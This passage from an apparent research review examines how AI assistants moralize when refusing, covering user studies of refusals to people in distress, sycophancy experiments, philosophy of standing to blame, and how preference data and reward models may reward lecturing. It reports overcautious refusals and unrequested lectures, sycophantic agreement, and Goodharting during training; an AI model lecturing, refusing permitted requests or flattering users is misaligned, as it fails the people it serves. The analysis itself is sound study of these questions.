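Now suppose that he also wants to carry his eight-year-old granddaughter on the back. Her safety isn't his to risk, so he can't dismiss a remark about it as interference in a private matter. He can still object if the assistant assumes the worst of him. An assistant that says "She'll need a helmet in her own size, and her feet have to reach the footrests" assumes he will act on the information, while one that says "A responsible grandfather wouldn't ask" treats his question as a sign that he is irresponsible. When a choice affects other people, respect for the user's autonomy is no longer a reason to avoid the subject, but it is still a reason not to treat the user as incapable.

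People's feelings don't neatly match this argument, which implies that users would resent correction most when a choice affects only themselves. Cox and colleagues compared personal choices about diet, sleep and money with social choices about voting, travel and saving water. The direct chatbot was less persuasive about the social choices than about the personal ones (2.39 against 2.84). It also caused slightly more anger about them (2.63 against 2.26), though that difference could be due to chance. With the polite chatbot, the kind of choice made almost no difference. One participant said that the direct chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not".

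Goodwill may explain the pattern, but this is a guess because the study did not measure it. Advice about a person's blood pressure is clearly for their benefit, while pressure to vote can seem to serve someone else's interests. Voting and watering a garden are also choices many people regard as their own business. The study had no case like the granddaughter's, where one identifiable person could get hurt.

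A lack of resentment also doesn't show that an assistant has respected someone's autonomy. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older participants judged two dilemmas about a runaway trolley and then read a model's argument for the opposite view. About 32% reversed their judgement on whether to divert the trolley towards one person to save five, and 37% on whether to push someone in front of it. The participants read reasoned arguments about imaginary cases, not reproaches, and changing one's mind after a good argument is an exercise of autonomy. But the result shows that people don't automatically resist a machine that disagrees with them about morals.

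*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with assistants, describes a more worrying pattern, in which an assistant ruled on a user's spending, dating, career or gaming over anything from ten to more than 200 exchanges. Users kept asking whether things were "okay", accepted the verdicts and often adopted the assistant's moral language as their own. They had asked for these judgements, and would probably have scored low on a scale of threats to freedom while giving up a good deal of their freedom.

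Praise raises a similar problem. The ethics paper *Should governments moralize health?* argues that calling a behaviour bad is likely to provoke blame and resentment, while calling the alternative good is likely to produce approval and gratitude. An assistant that praised users for eating salad might therefore avoid reactance altogether while still judging their choices.

### Refusals to people in distress

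People in distress who turn to an assistant often want something closer to company than information, so a refusal can hurt them more. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in July 2025, that is about a million people a week.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of how such users experience refusals. It draws on a survey of 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and on follow-up interviews with six of the users and ten of the professionals. One woman said of her first refusals, "I felt shame when it said 'I can't talk about that'". She also recalled the chatbot telling her she was bringing up something inappropriate. A man who knew he was dealing with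 "just the machine" still felt "kind of betrayed".

Several of the refusals that hurt contained no moral criticism. One man remarked that a single drink now tired him more than two had in his youth, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized", because he obviously knew that doctors existed. He also began to wonder what would happen to what he had told the chatbot, since it no longer seemed to be on his side. Removing moralizing from refusals would not have helped him, because he lost trust in the chatbot's goodwill over a reply that Li and colleagues' scheme would not code as condemnation.

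Gentler wording did not reliably help either. The woman who felt shame came to prefer blunt refusals to soft ones that changed the subject in warm, stock phrases, because with blunt ones she could at least tell she was being refused. She said the soft kind "pollutes the voice of the thing that's supposed to support you". She did like one app's line that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic", which puts the fault with the system, though an assistant would mislead users by saying this if it weren't true.

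The professionals saw the same danger, and one thought that a hopeless person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Most still supported sending people to human care, because they considered a chatbot's unpredictable answers the greater risk. In the survey, professionals rated refusals at 4.07 on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), and users rated them at 3.64. Both figures are near the neutral midpoint, although Tang and colleagues had drawn the examples largely from complaints in the news and on Reddit. Across both groups, participants expected better effects in the long run (4.07) than in the short run (3.49). Because the participants were few and all volunteers, the interviews show that refusals can cause shame but not how often they do.

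Ni and Yang use the term *abrupt refusal secondary harm* for the psychological harm a safety measure causes by suddenly cutting off an emotional conversation. Their argument draws on counselling, where ending therapy without a transition counts as abandonment, and on motivational interviewing, a method built on collaboration, acceptance and compassion. They present no new data from participants. In their proposed protocol, the assistant acknowledges the person's feelings, explains the limit, offers at least two safe options and takes responsibility for the cutoff. The protocol's checklist includes "No blame or stigma", and a sample line reads "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you."

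That is close to the British guidance on self-harm, which asks staff to be non-judgemental. Staff can be non-judgemental without being permissive. One clinician whom Tang and colleagues interviewed described having to break a client's confidence over suicidal intent, then working to repair the relationship after the client got angry. An assistant can likewise hold a limit without finding fault with the user. Ni and Yang didn't test their script on users, so we don't know whether it would achieve this. Some of its lines, such as "I can tell this matters to you", could soon become the kind of boilerplate that the woman in Tang and colleagues' study had learned to recognize and distrust.

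### What users do after a lecture

Critics of lecturing often argue that it drives people to rephrase the request, give up or ask a less careful source. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives may affect whether users change their plans, distrust the model or reword the request, but they have no data on this. In the study by Cox and colleagues, many of the people corrected by the direct chatbot said they would ignore it or not want to talk to it again, but they were predicting their own behaviour after an imaginary decision.

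Tang and colleagues' interviews include a few reports of what people actually did. One man got angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right, adding that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another came to accept the refusal as a machine's caution but "still felt like nobody could help me". A woman whose questions about prayer and ritual kept setting off ChatGPT's safeguards moved to Google's Gemini, which she found less deep but more willing to guide her. It isn't clear that Gemini was a less careful source. All three were reacting to refusals in general, and the interviews don't show whether a moral reproach would have made them more likely to leave.

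None of these studies recorded what users typed next. A company that runs an assistant could find out by randomly giving users either a plain refusal or a moralizing one, then counting how many reword the request, leave, or come back the following week. It would also have to read the reworded requests. A user who replies "it's my own phone" has supplied a fact the assistant needed, while one who resends the question as a scene from a novel may have learned to hide the real reason for asking.

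## When moral comment is warranted

The ratings in user studies come from the people who made the requests. When someone wants help reading a flatmate's messages, for example, the flatmate does not rate the reply. This is the best reason to doubt that an assistant should never raise a moral objection, since much of the harm from what users do falls on other people, and often only the assistant can mention those people.

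We expect people who help us to point out how our choices could affect others. A solicitor drafting a will that leaves nothing to a disabled son would normally point out what that could mean for him, and most clients would think less of one who didn't. An assistant also has far more users than any solicitor has clients, so if it makes each user slightly less likely to consider the other side of a quarrel, the total effect could be large.

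### Whether a neutral reply implies approval

An assistant that treats a bad request as routine may seem to approve of it. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested this with videos of Pepper, a talking robot. Their 58 online participants watched Pepper confirm that a colleague's experiment was still running on a lab computer. They then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and most thought it clearly wrong.

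Half of them next saw a person tell Pepper to knock over the computer, and Pepper asked whether to knock over the left one or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange about inspecting the computer. When everyone again rated the idea of knocking over a computer, the first group had become more tolerant of it, by about one standard deviation relative to the second. They also thought Pepper saw less wrong with it. Pepper had not agreed to anything, but people usually ask "which one?" only if they are willing to carry out the request.

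But only the first group heard anyone make the bad request, so the request itself could have caused the change, as Jackson and Williams acknowledge. Participants may also have reasonably concluded that the computers didn't matter much, which wouldn't show that their morals had weakened.

Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, dealt with the first problem by showing all 80 participants the same request. A person alone in an office told the robot Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video Pepper asked whether to steal the green one or the red one, and in the other it said it could not steal either because "steal" was a "forbidden action". People who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible. The data were about 19 times more likely if the refusal lowered the ratings than if the two replies had the same effect. Nobody saw a video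 without a reply, so the study can't show whether the refusal strengthened the norm against stealing or the question weakened it.

This is decent evidence for objecting to bad requests, but not for lecturing. Pepper's wooden refusal gave the decision and a reason, without reproaching the person or commenting on their character. The result also may not apply to chatbots. Williams and colleagues (2023) argue in *Voice in the Machine* that having a body is enough to make people trust a machine more and obey it more readily, and Jackson and Williams did not know whether a voice assistant such as Siri would have the same effect.

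### Matching the objection to the offence

Even a warranted objection can be too strong or too weak. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, showed another 58 people a scene in which Pepper teaches two students the game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call. The other then asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money.

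Pepper responded to each request with either a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or a harsh rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant watched all four combinations, in varying orders, and rated them on scales from 0 to 100.

Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the student who wanted a hint, and only this combination clearly made the robot less likeable. For the wallet request, they found the rebuke about right and the question slightly too soft, though the evidence for both was weak. The question did not noticeably reduce the robot's likeability in the wallet case, so Jackson and colleagues advise designers to err on the mild side.

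The rebuke also did not make either request seem worse. Ratings of how serious the request was, and of whether it was permissible for the robot to comply, depended on what the student had asked for and not on how Pepper objected. Jackson and colleagues suggest that neither response implied willingness to help, which would explain why neither weakened the norm. If so, an assistant can avoid seeming to approve of a request without scolding the person who made it.

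The experiment did not include a plain refusal like "I won't look in her wallet." The mild question was a veiled reproach, and some users would probably find it more irritating than a direct no. Participants also watched someone else receive the rebuke, which is more comfortable than receiving it. Still, they wanted the response to be proportionate to the offence, and Li and colleagues found that current models' condemnation did not increase with the seriousness of the request.

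Some researchers have built chatbots to correct people. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset for teaching chatbots to respond to unethical, rude or dangerous remarks with "constructive feedback". The chatbot was meant to work out which social rule, or *rule of thumb*, applied and guide the other person to follow it. Kim and colleagues recognized that such rules vary between cultures and change over time, and wanted chatbots to adapt when given new ones.

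The dataset appeared in the same year as ChatGPT. Its aim was reasonable for a chatbot that might otherwise play along with a racist joke. But a rule of thumb such as "You shouldn't read other people's messages" closely resembles what Li and colleagues code as a statement of principle. A model that learns to answer with such rules could easily start reciting them to people who already know them.

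### The harm done by constant agreement

*Sycophancy*, the excessive flattery of users or agreement with them, is the opposite failure to lecturing, and the evidence that it does harm is stronger than most of the evidence on lecturing. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. They also took the user's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit cases in which forum members had voted that the user was in the wrong.

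The Decoder's report on the study describes a case in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. Newer models may behave differently.

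The effects on people don't depend on which model wrote the replies. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were among those who received affirming replies, on seven-point scales.

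| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. Yet people rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, and said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that gave them. They often described it as "objective" or "fair". A developer who judged these replies by satisfaction would choose the ones that left people less willing to apologize. (Training a model for warmth can also cost it accuracy.)

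Disapproval evidently doesn't always make people defensive, though blame did this to many of the meat-eaters in Shulman and colleagues' experiments. Those readers had not asked for a view on their diet, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants were talking to an adviser about a dispute. The content may matter too, since the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The disapproving replies may have worked partly by reminding people that someone else was involved, which an assistant can do without judging anyone.

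Whether the reply was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or how much they wanted to make amends. Disapproving replies therefore still worked when they were friendly. The experiment did not include a harsh style, so it doesn't show what effect scolding would have had.

These results have two important limits. First, Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from harmful affirmation and how much from helpful disapproval. Second, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they chose ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts for the live chats. Nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize.

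Companies face complaints about preachy chatbots, and now also legal pressure over agreeable ones. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports their allegations that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, and that it can reinforce delusions and encourage people to harm themselves or others. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the complaints also accuse the company of failing to discourage suicide and violence. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards.

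Courts have not yet decided whether the claims in these lawsuits are true. But a company that trained its assistant never to discourage anything would be more exposed to such suits. An assistant that says "Please don't do this tonight" is discouraging suicide without lecturing, so a company can reduce moralizing and still let its assistant object.

### Who may blame whom

Even a deserved reproach can come from the wrong person. Philosophers call the entitlement to blame someone *standing*. Todd, in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, lists four conditions that philosophers have proposed for it. The critic must have good grounds for thinking the person did wrong, the wrong must be the critic's business, and the critic must not be a hypocrite or have been involved in the wrong.

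Todd gives the example of Ian, who keeps interrupting his partner. An acquaintance who disapproves may still have to keep quiet, because Ian could fairly tell him to mind his own business. If the acquaintance interrupts his own partner too, Ian can add "who are you to blame me?" Todd argues that only this second retort challenges a critic's moral standing in the deepest sense, because it accuses the critic of lacking commitment to the value he appeals to. On his view, a critic's involvement in the wrong matters only when it reveals the same lack of commitment.

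Assistants most often fail the condition about good grounds. They usually have only a few lines from one side of a story, and many accusations of bad intent rest on even less. Whether something is their business depends on the request. Someone who asks for a lobster recipe has not invited moral comment. But someone who asks for help writing a vicious letter is asking the assistant to take part, and can hardly object if it comments on its own role. The assistant has less standing to do so if it has just written an equally vicious letter for the same user.

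The charge of hypocrisy is harder to apply to a machine, which has no personal life in which to do what it criticizes. But if hypocrisy comes down to a lack of commitment, the charge can apply to models too. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed harmful actions, including forging a supervisor's signature, about 47% of the time. A model that approves of forgery in one conversation and reproaches somebody for a white lie in the next doesn't look committed to honesty.

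Some philosophers doubt that a chatbot can blame anyone. Whether it can depends partly on what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which blaming someone means judging that they have a mark against their moral record. A machine that can make any judgements could perhaps make that one. Todd holds that blame also involves a feeling such as indignation, and it is much less clear that a language model has such feelings.

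The philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams (2023), in *Rage Against the Machine*, argues that ChatGPT can only "play-act" at setting moral expectations for its users, because it doesn't understand moral norms. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue that respect between persons requires each to recognize the other's authority to make moral demands. Chatbots can't do this, in their view, so people who treat them as moral equals act against their own dignity. Feeling answerable to a chatbot's reproach would presumably be an example. *Beyond bullshit* makes a similar case about apologies, which chatbots produce because people say such things. If a chatbot's "I'm sorry" isn't really an apology, then it may not really be blaming users when it tells them they should be ashamed.

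### A reply to the sceptic

We can accept most of the sceptic's argument and still want assistants to raise moral considerations, since much of what is worth saying isn't blame. A cookbook can mention that lobsters may feel pain without anyone questioning its standing to do so. "Your brother will probably read this in front of his children" is equally useful whether it comes from a priest, a hypocrite or a program. That argument counts against an assistant saying "you should be ashamed", but not against the remark about the children.

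*Why does possessing standing to blame matter* goes further, arguing that challenges to a critic's standing are about the alleged wrong, not the critic. On this view, someone who says "mind your own business" is telling the critic something about what sort of wrong it was and whom it affected. A user who says "who are you to judge?" to a chatbot may then have a good point, which is that the chatbot has misunderstood the situation. The chatbot should respond to that point, and being a machine would neither excuse nor disqualify it.

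Silence isn't a safe default for the sceptic either, because people will draw moral conclusions from a machine's replies whether or not it has any moral authority. Participants in the robot experiments did so with Pepper's replies, and Cheng and colleagues' participants heard agreement in neutral replies. Users may also think an assistant is more objective than it is, so it does better to offer a consideration they can weigh than a verdict they might simply adopt.

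### Four distinctions

Whether the user asked matters most. When someone asks "Was I in the wrong?", the honest answer may be yes, and dodging the question would let them down. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) discusses proposals for an *artificial moral assistant* that helps people apply their own principles to a hard case. Such an assistant doesn't need to be certain what is right or claim authority over anyone. But it risks becoming an echo chamber, particularly for a user with bad principles. If a man believes that his wife owes him obedience, helping him apply that belief consistently would serve neither of them.

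When the user hasn't asked for moral comment, the case for offering it is much stronger if someone else could be harmed, as with the granddaughter on the motorbike. If only the user is at risk, a useful fact is usually enough.

An assistant can also judge what someone did without judging their character. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which grades emotional-support replies, includes a four-point scale for how strongly a reply backs up the user's own moral judgements. A neutral reply scores 1, a plain label such as "unfair" scores 2, emphatic condemnation of the act scores 3, and extending the judgement to someone's character scores 4. Stronger judgements need more evidence. One message can't show that someone is an unkind person, though it may be enough to show that they made an unkind remark.

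Length is the easiest of these to control. One sentence can point out something the user had missed. A second and third usually repeat the point in more general terms, so a comment about one letter becomes a lecture about family. If the user has read the objection and wants to go ahead, they learn nothing from hearing it again except that the assistant still disapproves.

### A cruel message

Suppose a woman's sister missed their mother's funeral. The woman asks an assistant to help her write a message telling the sister that their mother died ashamed of her, and says it should hurt.

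The user hasn't asked for moral advice, but she wants help hurting her sister, so a brief comment is warranted. "This will hurt her" would be useless, since that is the aim. By the test for useful warnings, the comment should tell the user something that she may not have considered and that could change her mind. The assistant might write an angry message about the funeral and add, "I've left out the line about your mum being ashamed. Your sister can never ask her whether it's true, so she may carry it for the rest of her life."

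Some developers would want the assistant to include the line, since adults are free to send unkind messages. That decision is about what to help with, and the assistant could make the same remark either way. An assistant that lectured might instead say, "Grief is no excuse for cruelty. Family is precious, and a kinder person would reach out with love." This condemns the woman a few days after she buried her mother and gives her nothing she could use.

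A sycophantic reply could be just as moralistic. "Your sister is selfish to the core and deserves every word" would please the woman, but it judges the character of someone who isn't there to explain herself and who may have been in hospital.

If the woman then asks, "Am I being awful?", she is asking for a judgement, and the assistant should give one. It could say, "I think that line is cruel, but being furious that she wasn't there isn't," which answers her honestly and criticises only the line. If she replies that her mother really did say it, that is relevant. The assistant may still prefer not to write the line, but it has no reason to explain again how much the words would hurt.

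The answer changes if she says that her sister recently tried to kill herself and that she hopes this will cause her sister's death. The assistant should then refuse to write any of it, and can say, "I won't help with this, because it could kill her." That is a serious moral objection, and calling the woman heartless would not strengthen it.

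## How preference data rewards moralizing

The refusal "I won't help with this, because it could kill her" gives a serious reason without judging the woman who asked. In Li and colleagues' study, however, the average model condemned the request in about 64% of its refusals. Preference data may explain part of this pattern. A rater who picks the better of two replies can reward a moralizing reply without liking it, if the other reply is worse.

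### What raters compare

Bai and colleagues describe how Anthropic collected its early comparisons in two sets. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. For the harmlessness data, they tried to bait a model into a harmful reply (*red teaming*) and judged which reply was more harmless.

Suppose a red-teamer asks how to secretly read a flatmate's messages. One reply explains how to install spyware, and the other declines and adds that spying is a betrayal of trust. The refusal should win easily, but the rater can't reward it for declining while marking it down for moralizing. A plain refusal would also have won, but the model didn't produce one.

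When both replies in a pair are refusals, the rater can favor the one without a lecture only if the two differ in that respect, and two refusals from the same model tend to be alike. In Anthropic's constitutional method, one model produced both replies in each pair, and it had already trained on disapproving rewrites. Pairs that set a lecture against a plain refusal are therefore probably rare in data collected this way. When they do occur, the rater's choice may have little to do with tone, because the rater was asked which reply was less harmful, and a lecture makes little difference to that.

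*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a dataset's *measurable preferences*, the ways in which the two replies in a pair differ, from its *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict which reply the rater chose. If the two replies in every pair share the same values, whether secular or traditional, the ratings can't show which values the raters prefer. Likewise, if every refusal in a dataset contains a lecture, the ratings can't show whether the raters like lectures.

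### How moralizing gets credit for declining

A reward model still has to give every reply a score, including kinds of reply that raters never compared. The usual way of turning scores into predicted preferences, described earlier, is called the *Bradley–Terry formula*:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here P(A beats B) is the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B, r_A and r_B are the two replies' scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The difference in scores that corresponds to a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)).

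Imagine a very simple reward model that notices only whether a reply declines and whether it moralizes:

Score = w_d · declines + w_m · moralizes

Each feature is 1 if the reply has it and 0 if it doesn't. The weights w_d and w_m are the points a reply earns for declining and for moralizing.

Now suppose that every refusal in the training data also moralizes, and that these refusals beat harmful answers 90% of the time. A refusal scores w_d + w_m and a harmful answer scores 0, so w_d + w_m must be ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. The data don't determine how to divide the 2.2 points between the two weights. Each row of this table fits the data equally well, but the rows give very different predictions for pairs that raters never saw.

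| Points for declining | Points for moralizing | Moralizing refusal beats harmful answer | Plain refusal beats harmful answer | Harmless answer with a moral remark beats the same answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 3.6 | −1.4 | 90% | 97% | 20% |

Ordinary training would produce the even split of 1.1 points each. Two features that always appear together receive the same correction at every step, so if their weights start equal, they stay equal. A penalty on large weights, which developers often add, also produces this split, because 1.1² + 1.1² is half of 2.2².

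The effect then spreads to requests that nobody should refuse. When the gambler asks for the betting formula, an answer that opens with a lecture on honest work scores 1.1 points higher than the same answer without it. The reward model predicts that raters would prefer the version with the lecture 75% of the time, although no rater has ever expressed a preference about such lectures. During reinforcement learning, the assistant would learn to lecture more often.

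The developer can fix this by collecting the missing comparisons. Suppose it adds pairs that compare a plain refusal with a moralizing one, and the plain one wins 80% of the time. Both replies decline, so w_d cancels out and the difference in their scores is −w_m. So w_m is −ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about −1.4. Because w_d and w_m must still sum to 2.2, w_d rises to about 3.6, as in the last row of the table. The gambler's answer with the homily now wins only 20% of the time.

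In this simple model, with only 100 such pairs, the estimate of w_m would have a margin of error of about half a point either way, which is easily enough to show that moralizing lowers the score. But correcting the tone also raises the reward for declining. A developer would also need many pairs in which refusing a harmless request loses, so that the assistant didn't start politely refusing such requests.

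Real reward models are neural networks that take the whole conversation as input, and they can differ from this example in either direction. If phrases like "this is wrong" are easier to detect than a refusal, they may get more than half the credit. Or the reward model may learn that moral language earns points only after a harmful request, in which case only refusals would contain lectures and the gambler would not get one. This second possibility would fit OpenAI's models, whose refusals had become more judgemental by GPT-5.3, even though OpenAI promised fewer moralizing preambles in that release.

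### The harsh assistant of 2022

Anthropic's early experiments show how moral language can build up when nothing in the process penalizes it. To produce training examples, Bai and colleagues had a model criticize and rewrite its own replies several times. In one sample, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first rewrite called stealing unethical and illegal, strongly advised against it, and suggested food banks. The next critique called this "perfect". The one after that recommended discouraging the user "in stronger terms", and the new version ended with "Please do not commit a crime." A final critique raised concerns about young children, and the last version began "Stealing is wrong, and can hurt other people and yourself."

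The person asking had mentioned not wanting to get caught, so they presumably already knew the act was forbidden. The critic model's instructions covered anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the reply but did not mention condescension, so the critic had reasons to call for more disapproval and hardly any to call for less.

Too much training by this method produced overly harsh replies, an example of *Goodharting*, in which a model raises its score in ways that no longer serve the score's purpose. The paper's sample replies also show some of this harshness. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", the new assistant objected to the stereotype, which was fair. It then recommended self-education so that the user could become "an equal opportunity employer", though nothing in the question suggested that the user employed anyone. It also recommended therapy if the user struggled with these issues.

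After Bai and colleagues revised the judge's principles, three of the 16 discouraged a lecturing tone, including one against replies that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The judge applied one randomly drawn principle at a time, so only about a fifth of the comparisons used one of these three. Several of the other principles encouraged that tone, including one under which the judge chose the reply that sounded more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi. A principle against preachiness helps only when one reply is preachier than the other, because the judge can then compare them on that basis, which was missing from the gambler example.

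When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it nearly always gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on its labels drifted towards extreme replies. The researchers therefore also limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 99% trains the reward model to score two replies about 4.6 points apart, while a label of 60% trains it to score them only 0.4 points apart. With the limit in place, a reply that was slightly more righteous than its rival could no longer receive a much higher score.

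Preference data can also reward bare refusals, the opposite of moralizing. Bai and colleagues suspect that workers rewarded the previous assistant's stock refusals because they had been told simply to choose the more harmless reply, and "I can't answer that" is about as harmless as a reply can be. When the team later tested its finished models, it told workers to prefer a reply that explained the harm over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Explained refusals did compete with bare ones in those tests, but because workers had been told to favor the explanations, we can't tell from the results whether they liked them.

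Raters seem to reward refusals, which also reinforces whatever tone the refusals are written in. This would help explain why models differ so much in tone. GPT-4o condemned only 4% of the harmful requests it refused, so safety training doesn't have to make a model moralize. If a developer's early refusals are stock apologies, later training may entrench the apology in the same way.

### What audits of training data have found

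If this account is right, refusals in real training data should usually contain moral language. Two audits are relevant, though neither counts moralizing directly.

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets and sorted them by reason, such as privacy, legality or missing information. They noticed that many of the replies appealed to ethical considerations, mostly alongside some other reason. They had thought of making this a category of its own but dropped it, because it overlapped too much with the rest. That overlap is what we would expect if models seldom give a reason like privacy without adding a moral gloss, but without the category we have no count. More than half of the refusals came from a large collection of chatbot conversations, and most of the others from sets of instructions with sample answers. Developers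 use such material as examples for a model to imitate, so the audit doesn't show which replies raters preferred.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, looked at a public dataset made for safety training. Most of its refusals open with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and continue with a rationale about illegality, danger or ethics. To see what models learn from each part, Kim and Kim trained copies of four small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals. Some copies were trained on refusals with both parts, some on the statement alone, and others on the rationale alone.

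They tested the copies on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" On one set of these, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% after training on both parts, 48% after training on statements alone and 71% after training on rationales alone. In all three cases it complied with 2% to 6% of harmful requests. So the curt opening statement caused most of the over-refusal, and the rationale, where any moralizing would be, caused much less.

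Training that reduces over-refusal may not also reduce lecturing. Asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on rationales alone lectured the user instead of saying that it wouldn't help. It called the act "highly illegal and dangerous" and reminded the user to "always prioritize safety and follow the law". Kim and Kim measured whether the models complied, not how they sounded, so a model that scores well on their tests could still lecture users.

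One of their comparisons does favour plainer wording. Some rationales named the act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", while others referred only to "this kind of behavior". The model trained on specific rationales answered 80% of the harmless questions in the same set, compared with 66% for the model trained on generic ones. A general remark fits almost any request, so a model may learn little from it about which requests are harmful, and it also gives the user little information.

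These experiments trained models on examples to imitate, a stage that usually comes before preference training. But a model that has learned to express disapproval when it declines will later write both replies in many of the comparisons used for preference training. The habit can then carry over into that stage without anyone choosing it.

### What happens when the replies do differ

Movva and colleagues examined seven datasets of paired replies. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the replies, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how much each one changed a reply's chance of winning, after adjusting for length. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset of human comparisons, replies that engaged with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often. On Chatbot Arena, replies that refused won 31 points less often. The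 researchers found that in many of the Arena pairs behind this result, one model had properly refused a toxic request and the voter had chosen the other model's unsafe answer.

None of the differences they highlight separates a lecturing refusal from a plain one. The nearest thing to evidence on unrequested moral comment comes from the Community Alignment dataset, for which one model wrote four replies to each prompt, with instructions to make them reflect diverse values. Replies that emphasized sustainability and eco-friendly options won 34 points less often.

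Three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so they were not especially hostile to the environment. Movva and colleagues think sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. Recommending a greener option is milder than moralizing, but the result supports the remedy in the gambler example, because when paired replies differed in how much they dwelt on a virtue the user hadn't asked about, raters strongly preferred the one that dwelt on it less.

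The penalty can also be too broad. A reward model trained on these choices might give a lower score to any response that mentions sustainability, even when someone has asked how to cut their carbon emissions. A developer who penalized all moral remarks could likewise lose the useful warnings.

Movva and colleagues also tried to repair the Arena data. They reversed up to 1,000 votes in which people had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, without hurting its other abilities. The repair is sensible for safety, but each reversed vote ranks a refusal above a harmful answer, so training also rewards any moral language in the refusal. Adding a plain version of the same refusal and ranking it first might avoid this.

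### Which refusals reward models score highly

After their user experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave the same five kinds of reply to five openly available reward models and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. They used 45 questions that look innocent and 440 that look harmful but can be innocent in context. Each question appeared once on its own, once with a harmless motive and once with a harmful one.

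The reward models often scored partial compliance lowest, although it was the kind of refusal people had liked best. When the motive was harmful, several of them scored direct refusal highest, which people had liked least. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models push assistants away from what users want, and that this partly explains why the nine assistants they tested seldom used partial compliance. But they didn't show that any of the nine were trained with these reward models.

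Several of these reward models scored a direct refusal like "I can't answer that" above an explained refusal, at least for users with bad motives. This suggests they had not learned to reward moralizing wherever it appeared, since explained refusals often contain moral language and the direct refusal contains none. The models also gave partial compliance low scores, but this need not mean they reward sternness. GPT-4o had written those replies to be deliberately vague, and Movva and colleagues found that raters consistently prefer direct answers.

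The models also differed on the harmful-looking questions. Two ranked a full answer first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. How an assistant refuses could therefore depend a good deal on which reward model its developer used.

### How LLM judges differ from voters

Developers increasingly use LLM judges to produce the comparisons as well as to test the finished assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method's statistics, describes a widely used dataset called UltraFeedback as a cheaper and broader source of preferences because AI supplied the ratings. If LLM judges rate refusals more favorably than people do, those higher ratings can end up in the training data.

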